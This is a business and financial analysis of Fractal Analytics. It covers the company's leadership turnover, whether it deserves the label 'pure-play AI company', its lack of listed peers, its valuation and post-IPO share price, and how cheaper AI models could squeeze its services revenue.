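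By 2006 the founders disagreed about how to grow. Some wanted to expand cautiously in India on small, steady contracts, while others wanted to spend heavily to win clients abroad. The venture-capital firms they approached in 2006 and 2007 were interested, but every offer required the founders to settle their dispute first.

The founders then chose Velamakanni as chief executive through a formal process. Reddy and Suryanarayan left soon afterwards, and some of their colleagues followed. By the time the dispute was over, the financial crisis of 2008 had made investors unwilling to fund the company. Fractal did not raise a large sum until 2013, when the private-equity firm TA Associates invested $25 million.

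By A Junior VC's figures, Fractal's revenue doubled from about $4 million in 2007 to $8 million in 2013, or roughly 12% growth a year. Fractal might have grown faster with outside money, but it had other problems besides the dispute. General Motors, which provided almost 10% of its revenue, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. If Fractal had raised money in 2007 and spent it on expanding rapidly abroad, the financial crisis might have hit it harder.

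The disagreement seems to have done more damage than the departures. Fractal won a trial project from Procter & Gamble in 2006, and by 2008 Procter & Gamble was using Fractal's work in the dashboards its managers used to make large marketing decisions. Two founders left between those years, but their departure evidently did not end the relationship.

This is only a partial test of what would happen now, because Fractal has never had to replace Agrawal or the founder whom the others chose to lead the company.

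A similar dispute would probably do less harm today. At the end of June 2026, Fractal still had most of the money from its offering, so it would not need to raise money from new investors during the dispute. A long deadlock is also less likely because the company has one chief executive, the founders lack voting control, and neither founder has a majority on the board.

### The managers below them

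In its pricing document, Fractal presented its "founders-led management team" as a strength and reported that its leaders had been with the company for more than 12 years on average. Long experience is useful in a business that depends on knowing its clients, and it could make a founder easier to replace if several other managers know the company nearly as well.

The founders may raise the leadership team's average tenure considerably. For example, if a team of ten averaged 12 years and included two founders with 25 years each, the other eight would average less than nine years. That is still a long time, but it better describes the team that would remain if the founders left.

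The figure also dates from before a series of changes in senior management, which the table lists.

| Date in 2026 | Manager | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | Mrunali Majmudar, head of consumer goods and retail | Left by mutual agreement |
| 27 March | Shashidhar Ramakrishnaiah, chief technology officer | Joined senior management |
| 30 April | Raja Rajeswari Aradhyula, chief design officer | Became an adviser and left senior management |
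| 30 April | Kunal Jain, founder of Analytics Vidhya, and Suraj Amonkar, head of AI research | Joined senior management |
| 1 May | Shailendra Pratap Singh, chief growth officer | Resigned for personal reasons |
| 6 July | Ashwath Bhat, chief financial officer | Fractal announced his resignation |
| 23 September | Matthew Gennone, chief commercial officer and chief executive of Cogentiq | Fractal announced his resignation |

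Fractal Analytics' *Outcome of Board Meeting* (2026), an exchange filing from 31 August, confirms that the company notified the stock exchanges of its chief financial officer's resignation on 6 July. The filing does not name him, but Sahi's *Fractal Analytics Appoints Shilpa Kedia As New CFO And Group CFO* identifies him as Bhat and says he stepped down that month.

Eight weeks after the announcement, Fractal named Shilpa Kedia as the successor, with a start date of 19 October. She had been chief financial officer of Johnson & Johnson's medical devices business in India and, earlier, head of investor relations at Hindustan Unilever. Velamakanni pointed out that she had spent much of her career at the kind of companies Fractal serves.

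Kedia's experience suits the job, but the timing was awkward. Fractal had no permanent finance chief for the last two months of Q2 FY27, and she was due to start only about two weeks before the board met to approve that quarter's results.

Gennone's departure may matter more for the strategy. In April, Fractal put him in charge of the new sales function and Cogentiq. sharpely's *Annual Reports and Financial Documents* (2026), which lists the company's exchange announcements, dates his resignation notice to 23 September, less than five months later. Unless Fractal had a replacement ready, some of his work probably fell to Velamakanni and Agrawal.

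Some turnover is normal after a company lists, particularly when it reorganises at the same time. Fractal also filled several posts from within, so it has experienced people below the founders. But it did not name a successor to either founder when it announced these changes. Bhat and Gennone, who would both have been plausible candidates for chief executive, resigned within three months of each other. Bhat had presented the results to investors alongside Velamakanni, and Gennone had run sales and the main product.

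## What "pure-play AI company" can mean

Fractal's managers presented it to investors as a "pure-play" AI company. In finance, a pure-play company has a single line of business, so its shares rise and fall with that business alone. Suppose AI work makes up a tenth of a conglomerate's value. If that work doubles in value and nothing else changes, the conglomerate's shares rise by 10%, while shares in a company that did only AI work would double. That company would also have no other business to offset its losses if AI did badly.

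Analysts also use pure plays to value other companies. To value a conglomerate's AI division, they can apply the ratio of share price to earnings of a listed company that does only AI. If investors pay 30 times earnings for the listed company, a division that earns ₹100 million might be worth about ₹3,000 million. This works only if the two businesses are alike, so it matters whether Fractal has a listed equivalent.

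"Pure-play" describes how many businesses a company has, not how it makes money. A pure-play AI company could sell access to its own models, license software or hire out engineers by the hour. A company is also a pure play in a particular field. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, is a pure play in IT services. Most of the difficulty with Fractal's label therefore comes from the word "AI".

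### Two phrases in one document

Fractal Analytics used two versions of the label in its February pricing document. The first reason it gave for the share price was that it was "India's leading pure-play enterprise AI company", a claim it credited to a report by the research firm Everest Group. Later, it called itself a leading "pure-play enterprise data, analytics, and AI company".

Everest Group's *Industry Overview* (2026) describes Fractal as India's leading pure-play company in data, analytics and AI. It never uses the narrower description that Fractal attributed to Everest, a pure-play "enterprise AI company".

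The label "pure-play AI company" leaves out data and analytics, which make up most of the market that Everest calls DAAI (data, analytics and AI). The table shows Everest's estimates of what companies worldwide pay outside suppliers for these services. The generative AI forecast for FY30 is calculated from Everest's growth rate.

| Part of the market | FY25 | Share of DAAI in FY25 | Forecast for FY30 |
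|---|---|---|---|
| All DAAI services | $143 billion | 100% | $310 billion |
| Core AI services | $46 billion | 32% | $172 billion |
| Generative AI services (part of core AI) | $14 billion | 10% | about $117 billion |

The other two-thirds of DAAI spending goes on work such as storing, cleaning and moving data. Everest correctly argues that AI depends on this work. The fuel retailer's pricing system, for example, would be useless without a feed of competitors' prices. But a company that built only the feed would also count as a DAAI company, though few people would call it an AI company.

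Fractal used the wider category to describe its potential market. It counted the whole $143 billion in its August 2025 draft prospectus, which India Infoline republished in part. A section of the pricing document is headed "Leading Player in a large and growing AI market", but it compares Fractal's growth with that of all DAAI services. Fractal's revenue grew by 18.0% a year between FY23 and FY25, against 11.0% for DAAI.

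Since then, at least, Fractal would have compared less well with the narrower AI market. Everest forecasts that core AI services will grow by about 30% a year between FY25 and FY30, and all DAAI services by 16.7%. Fractal's revenue grew by 14% in dollars in FY26, much closer to the forecast for the wider market. This is roughly the growth one would expect from a company that does a lot of data and analytics work alongside its AI work, though one year is weak evidence and Fractal may simply have lost market share to competitors.

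### Everest's role

Fractal commissioned and paid for the Everest report. It engaged Everest on 6 May 2025, about three months before filing its draft prospectus. According to the draft, the purpose was "confirming our understanding of the industry", and Everest had no connection to Fractal or its directors. Fractal warned investors that relying on the report carried risks.

Everest itself gave a stronger warning, describing the contents as opinions, "not representations or statements of fact", and telling readers not to use them to judge an investment. Fractal still made Everest's description its first qualitative argument for the share price.

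Companies going public in India often commission such reports, and the payment does not make Everest wrong. Before this engagement, Everest had also rated Fractal a "Leader" in its 2021, 2022 and 2024 surveys of specialist analytics and AI service providers. Those ratings are better evidence than the commissioned report that Fractal is among the strongest specialists, and they also show that Everest classed Fractal as a services company.

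Everest Group is generous to Fractal in parts of the commissioned report. In a passage on the "most widely recognized" AI models, it names OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 and Fractal's Vaidya as its three examples of language models. Vaidya would probably not be on such a short list if Fractal had not paid for the report.

### From "leading" to "first"

When Fractal filed its draft prospectus in August 2025, Outlook Business described it as India's "first AI-focused company to head for public markets". Being first to list is a separate claim from leading the field. Upstox, an online broker, wrote about the same filing more cautiously, placing Fractal in "the pure-play AI and data analytics space".

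By February 2026 people were combining the two claims. The broker Geojit headlined its article on the offering "India's first pure-play enterprise AI company", although its opening sentence referred to "enterprise AI and advanced analytics". White & Case, which advised the banks managing the offering, called Fractal "the country's first pure-play AI firm to be publicly listed".

Other sources described Fractal more carefully. ICICI Securities' *Capturing AI Revolution with Enterprise Solutions* (2026) kept "leading" and the longer phrase that includes data and analytics. National Herald's *India’s first pure-play AI firm lists at a discount* (2026) made the claim in its headline but qualified it with "billed as" in the article. Fractal's own legal adviser, Latham & Watkins, called it simply a "global enterprise artificial intelligence (AI) company".

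In November 2026, a headline on Moneycontrol's Hindi-language site described Fractal as India's first listed AI company, omitting "pure-play". That version of the claim is the hardest to defend, because large listed Indian IT companies were selling AI services long before Fractal went public.

Fractal is not first under Everest's longer description either. Everest lists LatentView Analytics, an Indian company that analyses data for large businesses, among the "pure-play DAAI service providers". LatentView's shares have traded since November 2021, more than four years longer than Fractal's. Its prospectus used a similar label, built on "analytics", the fashionable word in 2021. It cited another research firm, Zinnov, in calling LatentView one of India's leading pure-play data analytics services companies.

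### No definition from the regulator

SEBI's rules on share issues do not define "pure-play" or "AI company". They require the disclosures in an offer document to be true and adequate, so a company cannot describe itself in a way that misleads investors. But a company needs no certificate to use the label, and SEBI does not require a minimum percentage of its revenue to come from AI.

SEBI did not endorse Fractal's use of the label either. Fractal's abridged prospectus includes the standard warning that SEBI does not guarantee the accuracy or adequacy of an offer document.

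Fractal has one official industry label, but it is out of date. An Indian company's registration number contains a five-digit industry code. Fractal's is 72400, which stood for database activities in the classification India used in the early 2000s. The code describes what a company registered as, so it is no better a guide to Fractal's present work than the press headlines.

### Five tests for Fractal

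Without an official definition, one can test the label against what people might reasonably expect it to mean:

- The company has one line of business.
- Most of its revenue comes from work that involves AI.
- Most of its revenue comes from its own AI products.
- It builds its own AI models.
- Its revenue can grow without a matching increase in staff.

Only the test about lines of business comes from the financial meaning of "pure-play". The others concern what makes a business an AI business.

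Fractal is a pure play if its line of business is defined as data, analytics and AI. Its small second segment, Fractal Alpha, sells related software and training, and the company has no separate business in areas such as payroll processing or call centres. Whether it is a pure play in AI alone depends on how much of its work counts as AI.

#### Does older statistical work count?

Fractal's first project, the loan-approval models of 2000, shows why this is hard to answer. A common way to build such a model is logistic regression, a statistical method that dates from the 1950s. It turns facts about a borrower into a score, *s*, and then turns the score into a probability of default:

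p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Suppose the score is −3 plus 0.9 for each payment the borrower missed last year. Someone who missed none has a 5% chance of default, and someone who missed two has a 23% chance. A computer finds the values, here −3 and 0.9, that best fit past loans.

This could be called AI because modern models learn in a similar way. A computer also adjusts the numbers in a language model to fit data, though there are billions of them. Machine learning textbooks usually cover logistic regression early on. A lender also uses the result to make a decision that an employee once made, which is what many people mean by AI in business.

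The argument against this definition is that it covers almost any use of statistics. Banks used statistical models for decades without calling themselves AI companies. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the EU's AI Act exclude some uses of logistic regression from the law's definition of an AI system.

Everest defines AI broadly. Its "traditional AI" includes predictive analytics, demand forecasting and even rule-based automation, in which a program follows instructions that people wrote and learns nothing from data. Most of what Fractal has done since 2000 counts as AI under that definition, so calling it an "AI company" adds little to calling it an "analytics company".

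#### What the accounts show

Even with an agreed definition, an outsider could not calculate Fractal's AI revenue. The abridged prospectus lists only the company's two segments under revenue by product or service. It also breaks revenue down by industry, region and client size. None of these breakdowns separates language-model projects from database projects.

Such a split would be difficult, because one contract can include several kinds of work. The fuel retailer's system, for example, combined data feeds, fixed rules and machine learning. Nearly all of Fractal's revenue may qualify as AI if every contract that includes some AI is counted in full, but the share could be well under half if only the hours spent on the models count.

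Everest's market estimates give a rough benchmark. If Fractal's work had the same mix as the DAAI market, about 32% of its revenue in FY25 would have come from core AI services. To pass 50%, Fractal would have needed an AI share about one and a half times the market's. That is plausible for a company that began with predictive models, but Fractal has not published a figure that would confirm it.

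On Everest's forecasts, core AI will make up about half of all DAAI spending around FY29. A company with an average mix would then pass the test, perhaps without changing its strategy, because its clients were asking for more AI.

#### Products, models and staff

Fractal fails the test of earning most of its revenue from its own AI products, which brought in 4% in Q2 FY27. That figure slightly understates the role of its software. According to Everest, Fractal.ai includes a large collection of tools that Fractal's teams use in client projects but that it does not license separately. If Fractal priced those tools separately, its product revenue would rise even if clients paid the same total. But Fractal would pass the test only if the tools accounted for almost half of the price of its services.

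Model building is a stronger point for Fractal. It counts four generative "foundation models", a term for large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Besides Vaidya and Fathom, its projects include Kalaido.ai, which creates images from descriptions in several Indian languages. Another, Project Ramanujan, won the AI track of Meta's Hacker Cup, a programming contest, in 2024.

However, building a model can mean training one from scratch or adapting an existing one. Everest defines foundation models as ones that developers have pre-trained on massive datasets, and pre-training is the most expensive stage. Fractal says on Hugging Face that it built Fathom-R1-14B from a model released by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and that the extra training cost $499. Improving a good model so cheaply takes skill, but it is a much smaller undertaking than training one from scratch, so Fractal passes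 only if adapting another company's model counts.

Fractal does poorly at growing without a matching increase in staff. In FY26, its dollar revenue grew by 14% and its headcount by 12%. Business Standard's *Fractal Analytics bets on large AI deals, partnerships to drive growth* (2026) reported that Fractal expected acquisitions to help it grow faster. According to EconoTimes' *Fractal Weighs AI Startup Deals to Add Talent and Industry Expertise* (2026), Velamakanni said the company was discussing possible deals with 20 to 25 startups. The aim is to gain AI engineers and knowledge of particular industries, and a recent Swiss deal brought in employees as well as assets. Software companies also buy startups for their engineers, but a company that needed few extra people to grow would have less reason to.

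### The same tests for four other companies

**LatentView** is the closest match to Fractal. It earned revenue of about ₹8,480 million in FY25, a little under a third of Fractal's. It works only in data and analytics, and it has the same problem deciding which projects count as AI. Everest describes the companies in its group as mainly services firms that had not reported building any foundation models. LatentView's revenue grew by 32% in FY25, partly because it bought another analytics company, Decision Point, so the figure is a poor test of whether it can grow without adding staff.

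**TCS**, a diversified company, fails the test on AI revenue. In January 2026 it put its AI services at $1.8 billion a year, about 6% of its revenue. TCS chose its own definition, so the figure may be generous, but it is more than four times Fractal's total revenue at the current rate of about $400 million a year. TCS also tells investors more than Fractal does about how much AI work it sells.

TCS also shows a weakness in the staffing test. In the last quarter of 2025, its revenue was 5% higher in rupees than a year earlier, while its workforce was about 4% smaller. Excluding exchange-rate changes, revenue fell by nearly 3%. A shrinking company can raise its revenue per employee by cutting jobs, so the test is useful only if revenue is growing at constant exchange rates.

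**Palantir**, an American company that sells data and AI software to governments and businesses, has had that kind of growth. Its revenue rose 29% in 2024 while its workforce grew about 5%, and revenue rose another 56% in 2025, to about $4.5 billion. Its customers mostly pay for its own software, which connects to language models from other developers. Palantir therefore fails the test on building models, which suggests that a company can have excellent AI economics without its own foundation model. It began with software for combining and searching data, so the boundary between analytics and AI is unclear for Palantir too.

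**Anthropic**, the American developer of the Claude models, passes every test. It builds its own models and earns nearly all its revenue by selling access to them. In the first eight months of 2025, its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion, far faster than any company could hire.

| Test | Fractal | LatentView | TCS | Palantir | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
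| One line of business | Yes, if it is data, analytics and AI | Yes, on the same terms | Yes, but in IT services | Yes | Yes |
| Most revenue from work involving AI | Yes on a broad definition; unknown on a narrow one | Same as Fractal | No (about 6%) | Yes on a broad definition | Yes |
| Most revenue from its own AI products | No (4%) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Builds its own models | Yes, if adapting others' models counts | None reported | Not a significant business | None reported | Yes |
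| Revenue grows without matching staff | Barely, in FY26 | Unclear | No real growth | Yes | Yes |

No single one of the five tests makes Fractal the first Indian pure-play AI company to list. LatentView, which listed earlier, already had one line of business and, if older analytics counts as AI, did mostly AI work. Fractal does not pass the test on products, and its growth is still closely tied to its headcount. It is also not the first listed Indian company to have built a model, because Tech Mahindra, an IT services group that listed in 2006, launched Indus, a Hindi language model, in 2024.

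Fractal has a better claim if the tests are combined. It was probably the first company on India's main exchanges that both specialised in data, analytics and AI and had released its own generative models. LatentView specialised in the same fields but had no such models, and Tech Mahindra, which did have one, was not a specialist. The distinction is real, but it depends on models that bring Fractal very little revenue.

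"First" could also be true under a narrow definition of AI, if work that meets the definition made up more than half of Fractal's revenue in February 2026 and less than half of LatentView's. Neither company publishes the figures needed to check this.

### The claim that Fractal has no listed peer

An Indian offer document normally compares a company's accounting ratios with those of similar listed companies. Fractal Analytics gave no such figures in its pricing document because, it said, no listed company in India or elsewhere had a similar business model. It presented the lack of similar companies as a sign of its distinctive position, but also listed it among the risks to investors in its price advertisement.

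Everest divides Fractal's competitors into three groups, and Fractal argued that it did not belong in any of them.

| Group | Everest's examples | How Fractal distinguished itself |
|---|---|---|
| Diversified IT services | Accenture, Coforge, Globant, Happiest Minds, Persistent Systems | They also sell other IT services, have fewer patents per 1,000 employees and have not reported building generative models |
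| Specialist data, analytics and AI services | Artefact, LatentView, Quantiphi, Quantium, Tiger Analytics, Tredence | They mainly sell custom services, may be weak in some industries or functions, and have few patents and little generative AI software |
| Product companies | C3.ai, Palantir | They earn much of their revenue from licences, with services attached, and have not reported building generative models |

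#### Diversified IT companies

These companies do sell different things, so a slump in demand for cybersecurity would hurt Accenture much more than Fractal. But the gap may be narrowing. EconoTimes cited a finding by the credit-rating agency Crisil that nearly half of the deals among 26 large Indian IT companies over two financial years involved AI. These were probably acquisitions, so they reflect the companies' plans more than what they sell now.

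Patents are a weaker reason. Fractal had 28 registered patents in January 2026, or about five per 1,000 employees. An IT company with 100,000 employees would need about 490 to match that, even if most of its staff did work that can't be patented. Everest also counts each country's patent on the same invention separately, so the 28 may cover far fewer inventions. A patent affects the business model only if it brings in revenue or keeps competitors out, and Fractal gave no evidence of either in this argument.

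A peer comparison could reasonably include these companies, with some allowance for the differences. Like Fractal, they sell skilled work to large businesses, and their main cost is salaries. An investor could learn a good deal from them about whether a change in wages or exchange rates would hurt Fractal.

#### Specialist services companies

Fractal set these competitors apart because they "primarily operate as services firms". This is the weakest part of the argument, because Fractal also primarily operates as a services firm.

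Fractal's claim that many specialists may lag outside a few areas is also vague. Fractal did not say whether this applied to LatentView, the only one of Everest's six examples with its own listed shares. Since the claim was about listed peers, the argument against this group depends entirely on LatentView.

Fractal had more than three times LatentView's revenue in FY25, has built models and owns a small software business. Everest adds that Fractal offers some tools directly to consumers, including MarshallGoldsmith.ai, a coaching assistant, and has invested in Analytics Vidhya, whose community had more than 4.9 million registered users in March 2025. The two companies differ much less in how they earn money than in what they do, because well over 90% of Fractal's revenue comes from services.

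#### Product companies

Fractal was right to distinguish itself from Palantir, because a company that gets most of its revenue from its own software can grow in a way that Fractal so far has not. But Fractal described the difference oddly when it wrote that it "complements its product portfolio with standalone DAAI services", since most of its revenue comes from services.

Fractal also said that neither Palantir nor C3.ai had matched its four generative models. That may be true of its research, but it is a weak reason to treat Fractal as a different kind of business, since Fractal had reported no revenue from Vaidya or Fathom.

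#### Unique in combination

The remaining possible meaning is the combination of specialist services, some products and in-house models in one listed company. Fractal may well have been the only company with all three, but almost any company is unique if the list of features is long enough. A bakery that also rents out a hall and publishes a cookbook may have no exact equivalent in its city, but someone buying the business would still want to know what other bakeries sell for.

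A useful peer only has to be similar enough for an analyst to allow for the differences. LatentView is similar enough for most of Fractal's revenue, and a few of the diversified IT companies probably are too. Fractal could have shown these companies' figures and then explained why it deserved a higher or lower valuation. Without them, brokers had to repeat the claim that Fractal had no listed peers or find their own comparisons. Sushil Finance (2026) told its clients that there were "no listed peers to compare with as per the RHP [red herring prospectus]", and in the next sentence called the issue "very aggressively priced".

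## Valuation, and whether better AI helps or hurts Fractal

Even without a listed peer, investors could compare Fractal's share price with its profit, usually by using the price-to-earnings (P/E) ratio, which is the share price divided by annual profit per share. Fractal reported a profit of ₹13.36 a share for FY25, after allowing for extra shares it might have to issue. At ₹900 a share, its P/E ratio was about 67.

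The Nifty 50, an index of 50 large Indian companies, had a ratio of 22.35 in early February 2026, according to Fractal's allotment notice. Investors paid three times as much for each rupee of Fractal's profit as for each rupee of the index's. That can be sensible if profit grows quickly. Profit per share would have to triple for Fractal's ratio to fall to 22 at the same share price. This would take a little over four years at 30% a year, the rate at which Fractal's total profit grew in FY26, or six years at 20%.

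The ratio of 67 makes Fractal look cheaper than it was, because its FY25 profit included a tax benefit and a one-off gain. Without them, the ratio would have been about 92.

### Why some reports gave a ratio above 100

Entrepreneur India's *Fractal IPO* mentioned a P/E ratio of more than 100. Doubling Fractal's latest half-year profit to estimate a full year gives such a ratio. Fractal earned ₹709 million in April to September 2025, or ₹1,418 million when doubled. National Herald put the company's value at listing at ₹15,476.86 crore (₹154,769 million), which is 109 times the doubled figure.

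Doubling first-half profit gave too low an estimate for the full year because Fractal earns more in the second half, as its FY25 results had already shown. Fractal earned about ₹2,870 million in FY26, so buyers at ₹900 a share had paid about 54 times that year's profit.

Fractal's thin profit margin also raises its P/E ratio. At the offer price, the company was worth 4.7 times its FY26 revenue. Dividing 4.7 by the net margin of 8.7% gives a P/E of 54. With a margin of 12% and the same revenue, the P/E would have been 39.

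Some of the optimism about Fractal depends on its margin rising. The day after the listing, PL forecast that revenue would grow 19.3% a year in dollars between FY26 and FY28, and net profit 44.5% a year in rupees. If the exchange rate didn't change, the net margin would have to rise by almost half in two years to meet both forecasts. PL called the shares inexpensive and set a target price of ₹1,260.

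Morgan Stanley was more measured in March, calculating that the shares cost 27 times its forecast of FY28 profit. This was at the upper end of the range for comparable companies, but it thought strong growth justified the price. Its analysts evidently found companies comparable to Fractal, although the offer documents said there were none. Morgan Stanley had also helped manage the offering, so its recommendation to buy calls for some caution.

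### The higher price in July 2025

Seven months before the offering, some of Fractal's shareholders sold shares privately for ₹5,550 each, or ₹1,110 after adjusting for the bonus shares that Fractal issued later in July 2025. Buyers in the public offering paid 19% less than the adjusted price.

The July sales are a weak guide to the whole company's value. The July sales listed in Fractal Analytics' pricing document covered only about 1% of its shares, and 94% of those shares were sold on a single day. Still, the buyers paid real money, and by February they had a paper loss.

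The pricing document also compares ₹900 with a price of ₹304 for 22.6 million shares that Fractal created in January 2026. This comparison is less useful because those shares came from converting older preference shares, and ₹304 is based on the price when Fractal first issued the preference shares.

### The software sell-off and the first day of trading

Fractal sold its shares during a bad fortnight for Indian software companies. On 30 January, Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. The plug-ins automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The following Wednesday, shares of Indian IT exporters fell 6%, according to Reuters' *Indian tech stocks slump as Anthropic’s AI tool raises global staffing concerns* (2026). Investors feared that businesses would use such tools instead of paying outside companies for staff.

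The Nifty IT index of Indian technology companies then fell 8.2% in the week Fractal was taking bids. By the end of that week, the sector had lost about $50 billion in market value since the start of February (The Financial Express, *AI fears wipe out $50b from Indian IT stocks in Feb*, 2026). J.P. Morgan analysts described another worry, that AI would lead clients to move their spending elsewhere.

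Bids for Fractal's shares came to about 2.7 times the number on offer, according to Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO Listing* (2026). But individuals bidding between ₹200,000 and ₹1 million bid for only 82% of the shares reserved for them, and bids did not cover the whole offering until the last day.

Enthusiasm had also faded in the "grey market", where people trade shares informally before a listing. Buyers there had once paid about ₹180 above the offer price, but by the eve of the listing the premium was ₹28.

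On 16 February the shares opened at ₹876 on NSE and ₹900 on BSE. Reports of the closing price conflict. Caproasia's *India AI Company Fractal Analytics India NSE IPO Share Price Decreased -5.9%* (2026) gave ₹847.15 on NSE, while TechCrunch's *Fractal Analytics' muted IPO debut signals persistent AI fears in India* gave ₹873.70 and called it a 7% fall.

The NSE close was ₹847.15, or 5.9% below the ₹900 offer price. Trendlyne recorded a price of ₹888.25 the next day, up ₹41.10, which implies the same close. Reuters noted that PL's target of ₹1,260 was about 49% above the last close, which also implies a close near ₹847. TechCrunch's numbers are inconsistent, because ₹873.70 is only 3% below the offer price.

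### The share price since February

The shares have risen and fallen a lot, usually around quarterly results. The prices in the table come from Trendlyne, Reuters and IIFL's *Fractal Analytics Ltd Historical Data* (2026). The March, mid-May and July prices are intraday.

| Date in 2026 | Price (₹) | Compared with ₹900 | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | 847.15 | −6% | First day of trading |
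| Early March | 793 | −12% | Results for October to December |
| Mid-May | 1,097.55 | +22% | Results for January to March |
| 20 May | 933.65 | +4% | A week after those results |
| Late July | 795 | −12% | Results for April to June |

Fractal's profit rose over this period, so its shares became cheaper relative to earnings. At ₹795, they cost roughly 43 times the profit per share of the previous four quarters.

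Fractal's shares were up about 13% on 4 November, according to Moneycontrol, after the company reported that its quarterly profit had more than doubled. Other Indian IT companies' shares had also risen after their results, but by less. The bank BNP Paribas, which follows 15 of these companies, found a median rise of 5%, according to IANS. Their shares had fallen by about 23% earlier in the year. Fractal's investors may have been pleased by the profit, the recovery in technology clients' spending, or both, though a weaker rupee had contributed to the profit.

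Brokers disagree about what the shares are worth. In July, six brokers rated Fractal a "buy" on average, with a median price target of ₹1,010. Ambit Capital had just started covering the company with a "sell" rating and a target of ₹710. It argued that AI was disrupting the industry's growth and estimated that 37% of Fractal's business was in sectors prone to disruption by generative AI. Ambit was also concerned about Fractal's dependence on its ten largest clients.

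### The argument that better AI will hurt Fractal

The pessimistic case has four steps:

1. Fractal sells hours of skilled work.
2. AI reduces the number of hours a project needs.
3. Clients keep the saving by paying lower prices.
4. Fractal's revenue therefore falls unless it wins enough extra projects.

Fractal's management accepts more of this than one might expect. Its disagreement is mostly about how many extra projects there will be.

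#### Whether Fractal sells hours

Management responds that Fractal is moving away from charging for time. But 58% of its revenue was still priced by input in July 2026, so the pessimists are right about most of the revenue for now.

Pricing by results may also give Fractal less protection than it seems to. A September 2026 Reuters report, which appears in Zerodha's *HCL Technologies*, described TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech as also tying more of their fees to results while clients demanded steep price cuts. If every supplier offers a price for the finished job, the client can choose the lowest.

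#### How much work AI removes

On Fractal's July call, Velamakanni said work that would once have taken a year could now take a month. He expected some services to disappear, including dashboards and one-off analyses, which are traditional products of an analytics company. But he thought the lost work would be a small part of the total.

Outside estimates of the damage have been lower. Rediff's *What Caused Nifty IT's 6% Fall On Thu?* (2026) quoted an analyst who expected tools such as Claude Cowork to affect 5% to 10% of core coding work and 10% to 15% of operations such as finance and procurement. Both sets of figures can be right, because AI can make one project twelve times faster while barely changing a supplier's other work.

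Large companies may also adopt the tools slowly. Yugal Joshi, a partner at Everest Group, told Rediff that hype makes it hard to tell a real leap from an ordinary improvement, but he thought Claude Cowork looked like a leap. AI models have improved since then, so estimates from February could well be too low.

#### Who keeps the saving

The evidence from other Indian IT companies supports the pessimists. BNP Paribas reported in November that clients were demanding a share of the productivity gains from AI, and that this was shrinking older contracts and lowering prices. Fractal may have more bargaining power than a company that does routine programming, but its clients are large and can ask several suppliers to bid. Velamakanni told analysts in July that competition was increasing and that formal tenders were getting bigger.

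Fractal's best counter-evidence is its gross margin, which rose slightly from a year earlier to 45.7% in April to June 2026. If clients were taking the whole saving and more, the margin should have been falling. But Bhat's explanation of the change is less reassuring:

| Cause | Effect on gross margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Weaker rupee | +2.73 |
| Annual pay rise | −0.75 |
| More staff, to support future growth | −1.69 |
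| Total | +0.29 |

Without the currency effect, the margin would have fallen by about 2.4 points. Bhat did not blame lower prices, and the new staff may later bring in enough revenue to cover their cost. Still, if AI were saving Fractal many hours and Fractal were keeping much of the benefit, the margin would probably have improved even without the currency effect.

#### Whether extra projects make up for it

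The number of extra projects Fractal needs depends on how much time AI saves and how much of the saving clients keep. Let *c* be the share of hours that AI removes and *k* the share of the saving that goes to clients. Revenue per project falls by *k* × *c*, so to keep its revenue steady Fractal needs this many times as many projects:

1 / (1 − *k* × *c*)

The table gives the increase in projects for several cases. The last row is Velamakanni's example of a year's work taking a month.

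| Hours AI removes | Extra projects needed if clients keep the whole saving | If clients keep half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 30% | 43% | 18% |
| 50% | 100% | 33% |
| 92% | 1,100% | 85% |

The effect on Fractal depends heavily on how much of the saving it keeps. If AI halves the hours per project and Fractal keeps half the saving, it would need a third more projects to keep revenue steady. Total hours would still fall by a third, so Fractal could make more profit with fewer people.

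Velamakanni argued in July that there would be far more than enough new projects. He said there are now a thousand deals where there were once ten. Taken literally, a hundred times as many deals at a twelfth of the size would be more than eight times as much work. He also estimated that large companies would raise technology spending from 4.5% of their revenue to as much as 6%, and said AI work would take money from consulting, advertising and market research.

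In a November statement published by Business Standard, he added that AI models were becoming more capable every week and cheaper every quarter. Within a few quarters, he said, companies would find it "irresponsible and downright risky" to leave their most important decisions unchanged. This is plausible, because a company that ignored a cheap and much better way to set prices could lose customers to a rival that used it.

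But clients who need to change may not pay Fractal to help them. Cheaper models lower the cost of Fractal's projects, and they also make it easier for a client's own employees to do the work. Velamakanni claims that Cogentiq often beats systems that clients build themselves, but the platform's sales are still very small.

Fractal's revenue has grown so far, which means new work has more than replaced whatever AI has removed. But the growth is much more modest than the talk of a thousand deals. Excluding exchange-rate effects, revenue rose 9% and 10% from a year earlier in the first two quarters of FY27, and it fell 0.4% from the January–March quarter of 2026 to the April–June quarter.

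Velamakanni said revenue excluding technology, media and telecoms clients grew by 37% in April to June. Removing a similar currency effect leaves roughly 25%, which is still strong. But technology companies are probably the clients best able to do this work themselves with AI, so excluding them may hide an early sign of what other clients will do. Velamakanni said some technology companies were cutting running costs to pay for AI investment, much as the J.P. Morgan analysts had feared in February.

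New work has not yet offset the pressure on prices across the wider sector. BNP Paribas expected revenue growth at Indian IT companies, excluding acquisitions, to be weaker in FY27 than in FY26, with a recovery in FY28. Fractal has reason to expect better because more of its work involves AI, but it faces the same pressure.

### Competition from AI developers

Fractal treats OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, along with Databricks, which sells software for managing data. Velamakanni said in July that five of Fractal's largest deals that quarter had come through a partner. He said partners increasingly influence which suppliers a client considers for its biggest projects, although they still brought Fractal little revenue.

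AI developers also do similar deployment work. OpenAI employs "forward-deployed engineers", who work with a client's staff to connect OpenAI's models to the client's data and build systems around them, and Anthropic employs engineers in similar roles. In February 2026 OpenAI also launched Frontier, a platform with much the same purpose as Cogentiq. Companies use it to build and manage agents that work with their existing systems.

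A developer has some advantages over Fractal in this work. Its engineers can learn about new models before outsiders do, and it can afford to charge little for their time if the client then spends heavily on the models. It can also turn a common request into a standard feature. For example, the Claude Cowork plug-ins for data analysis could let a client's employees answer questions they would once have sent to Fractal.

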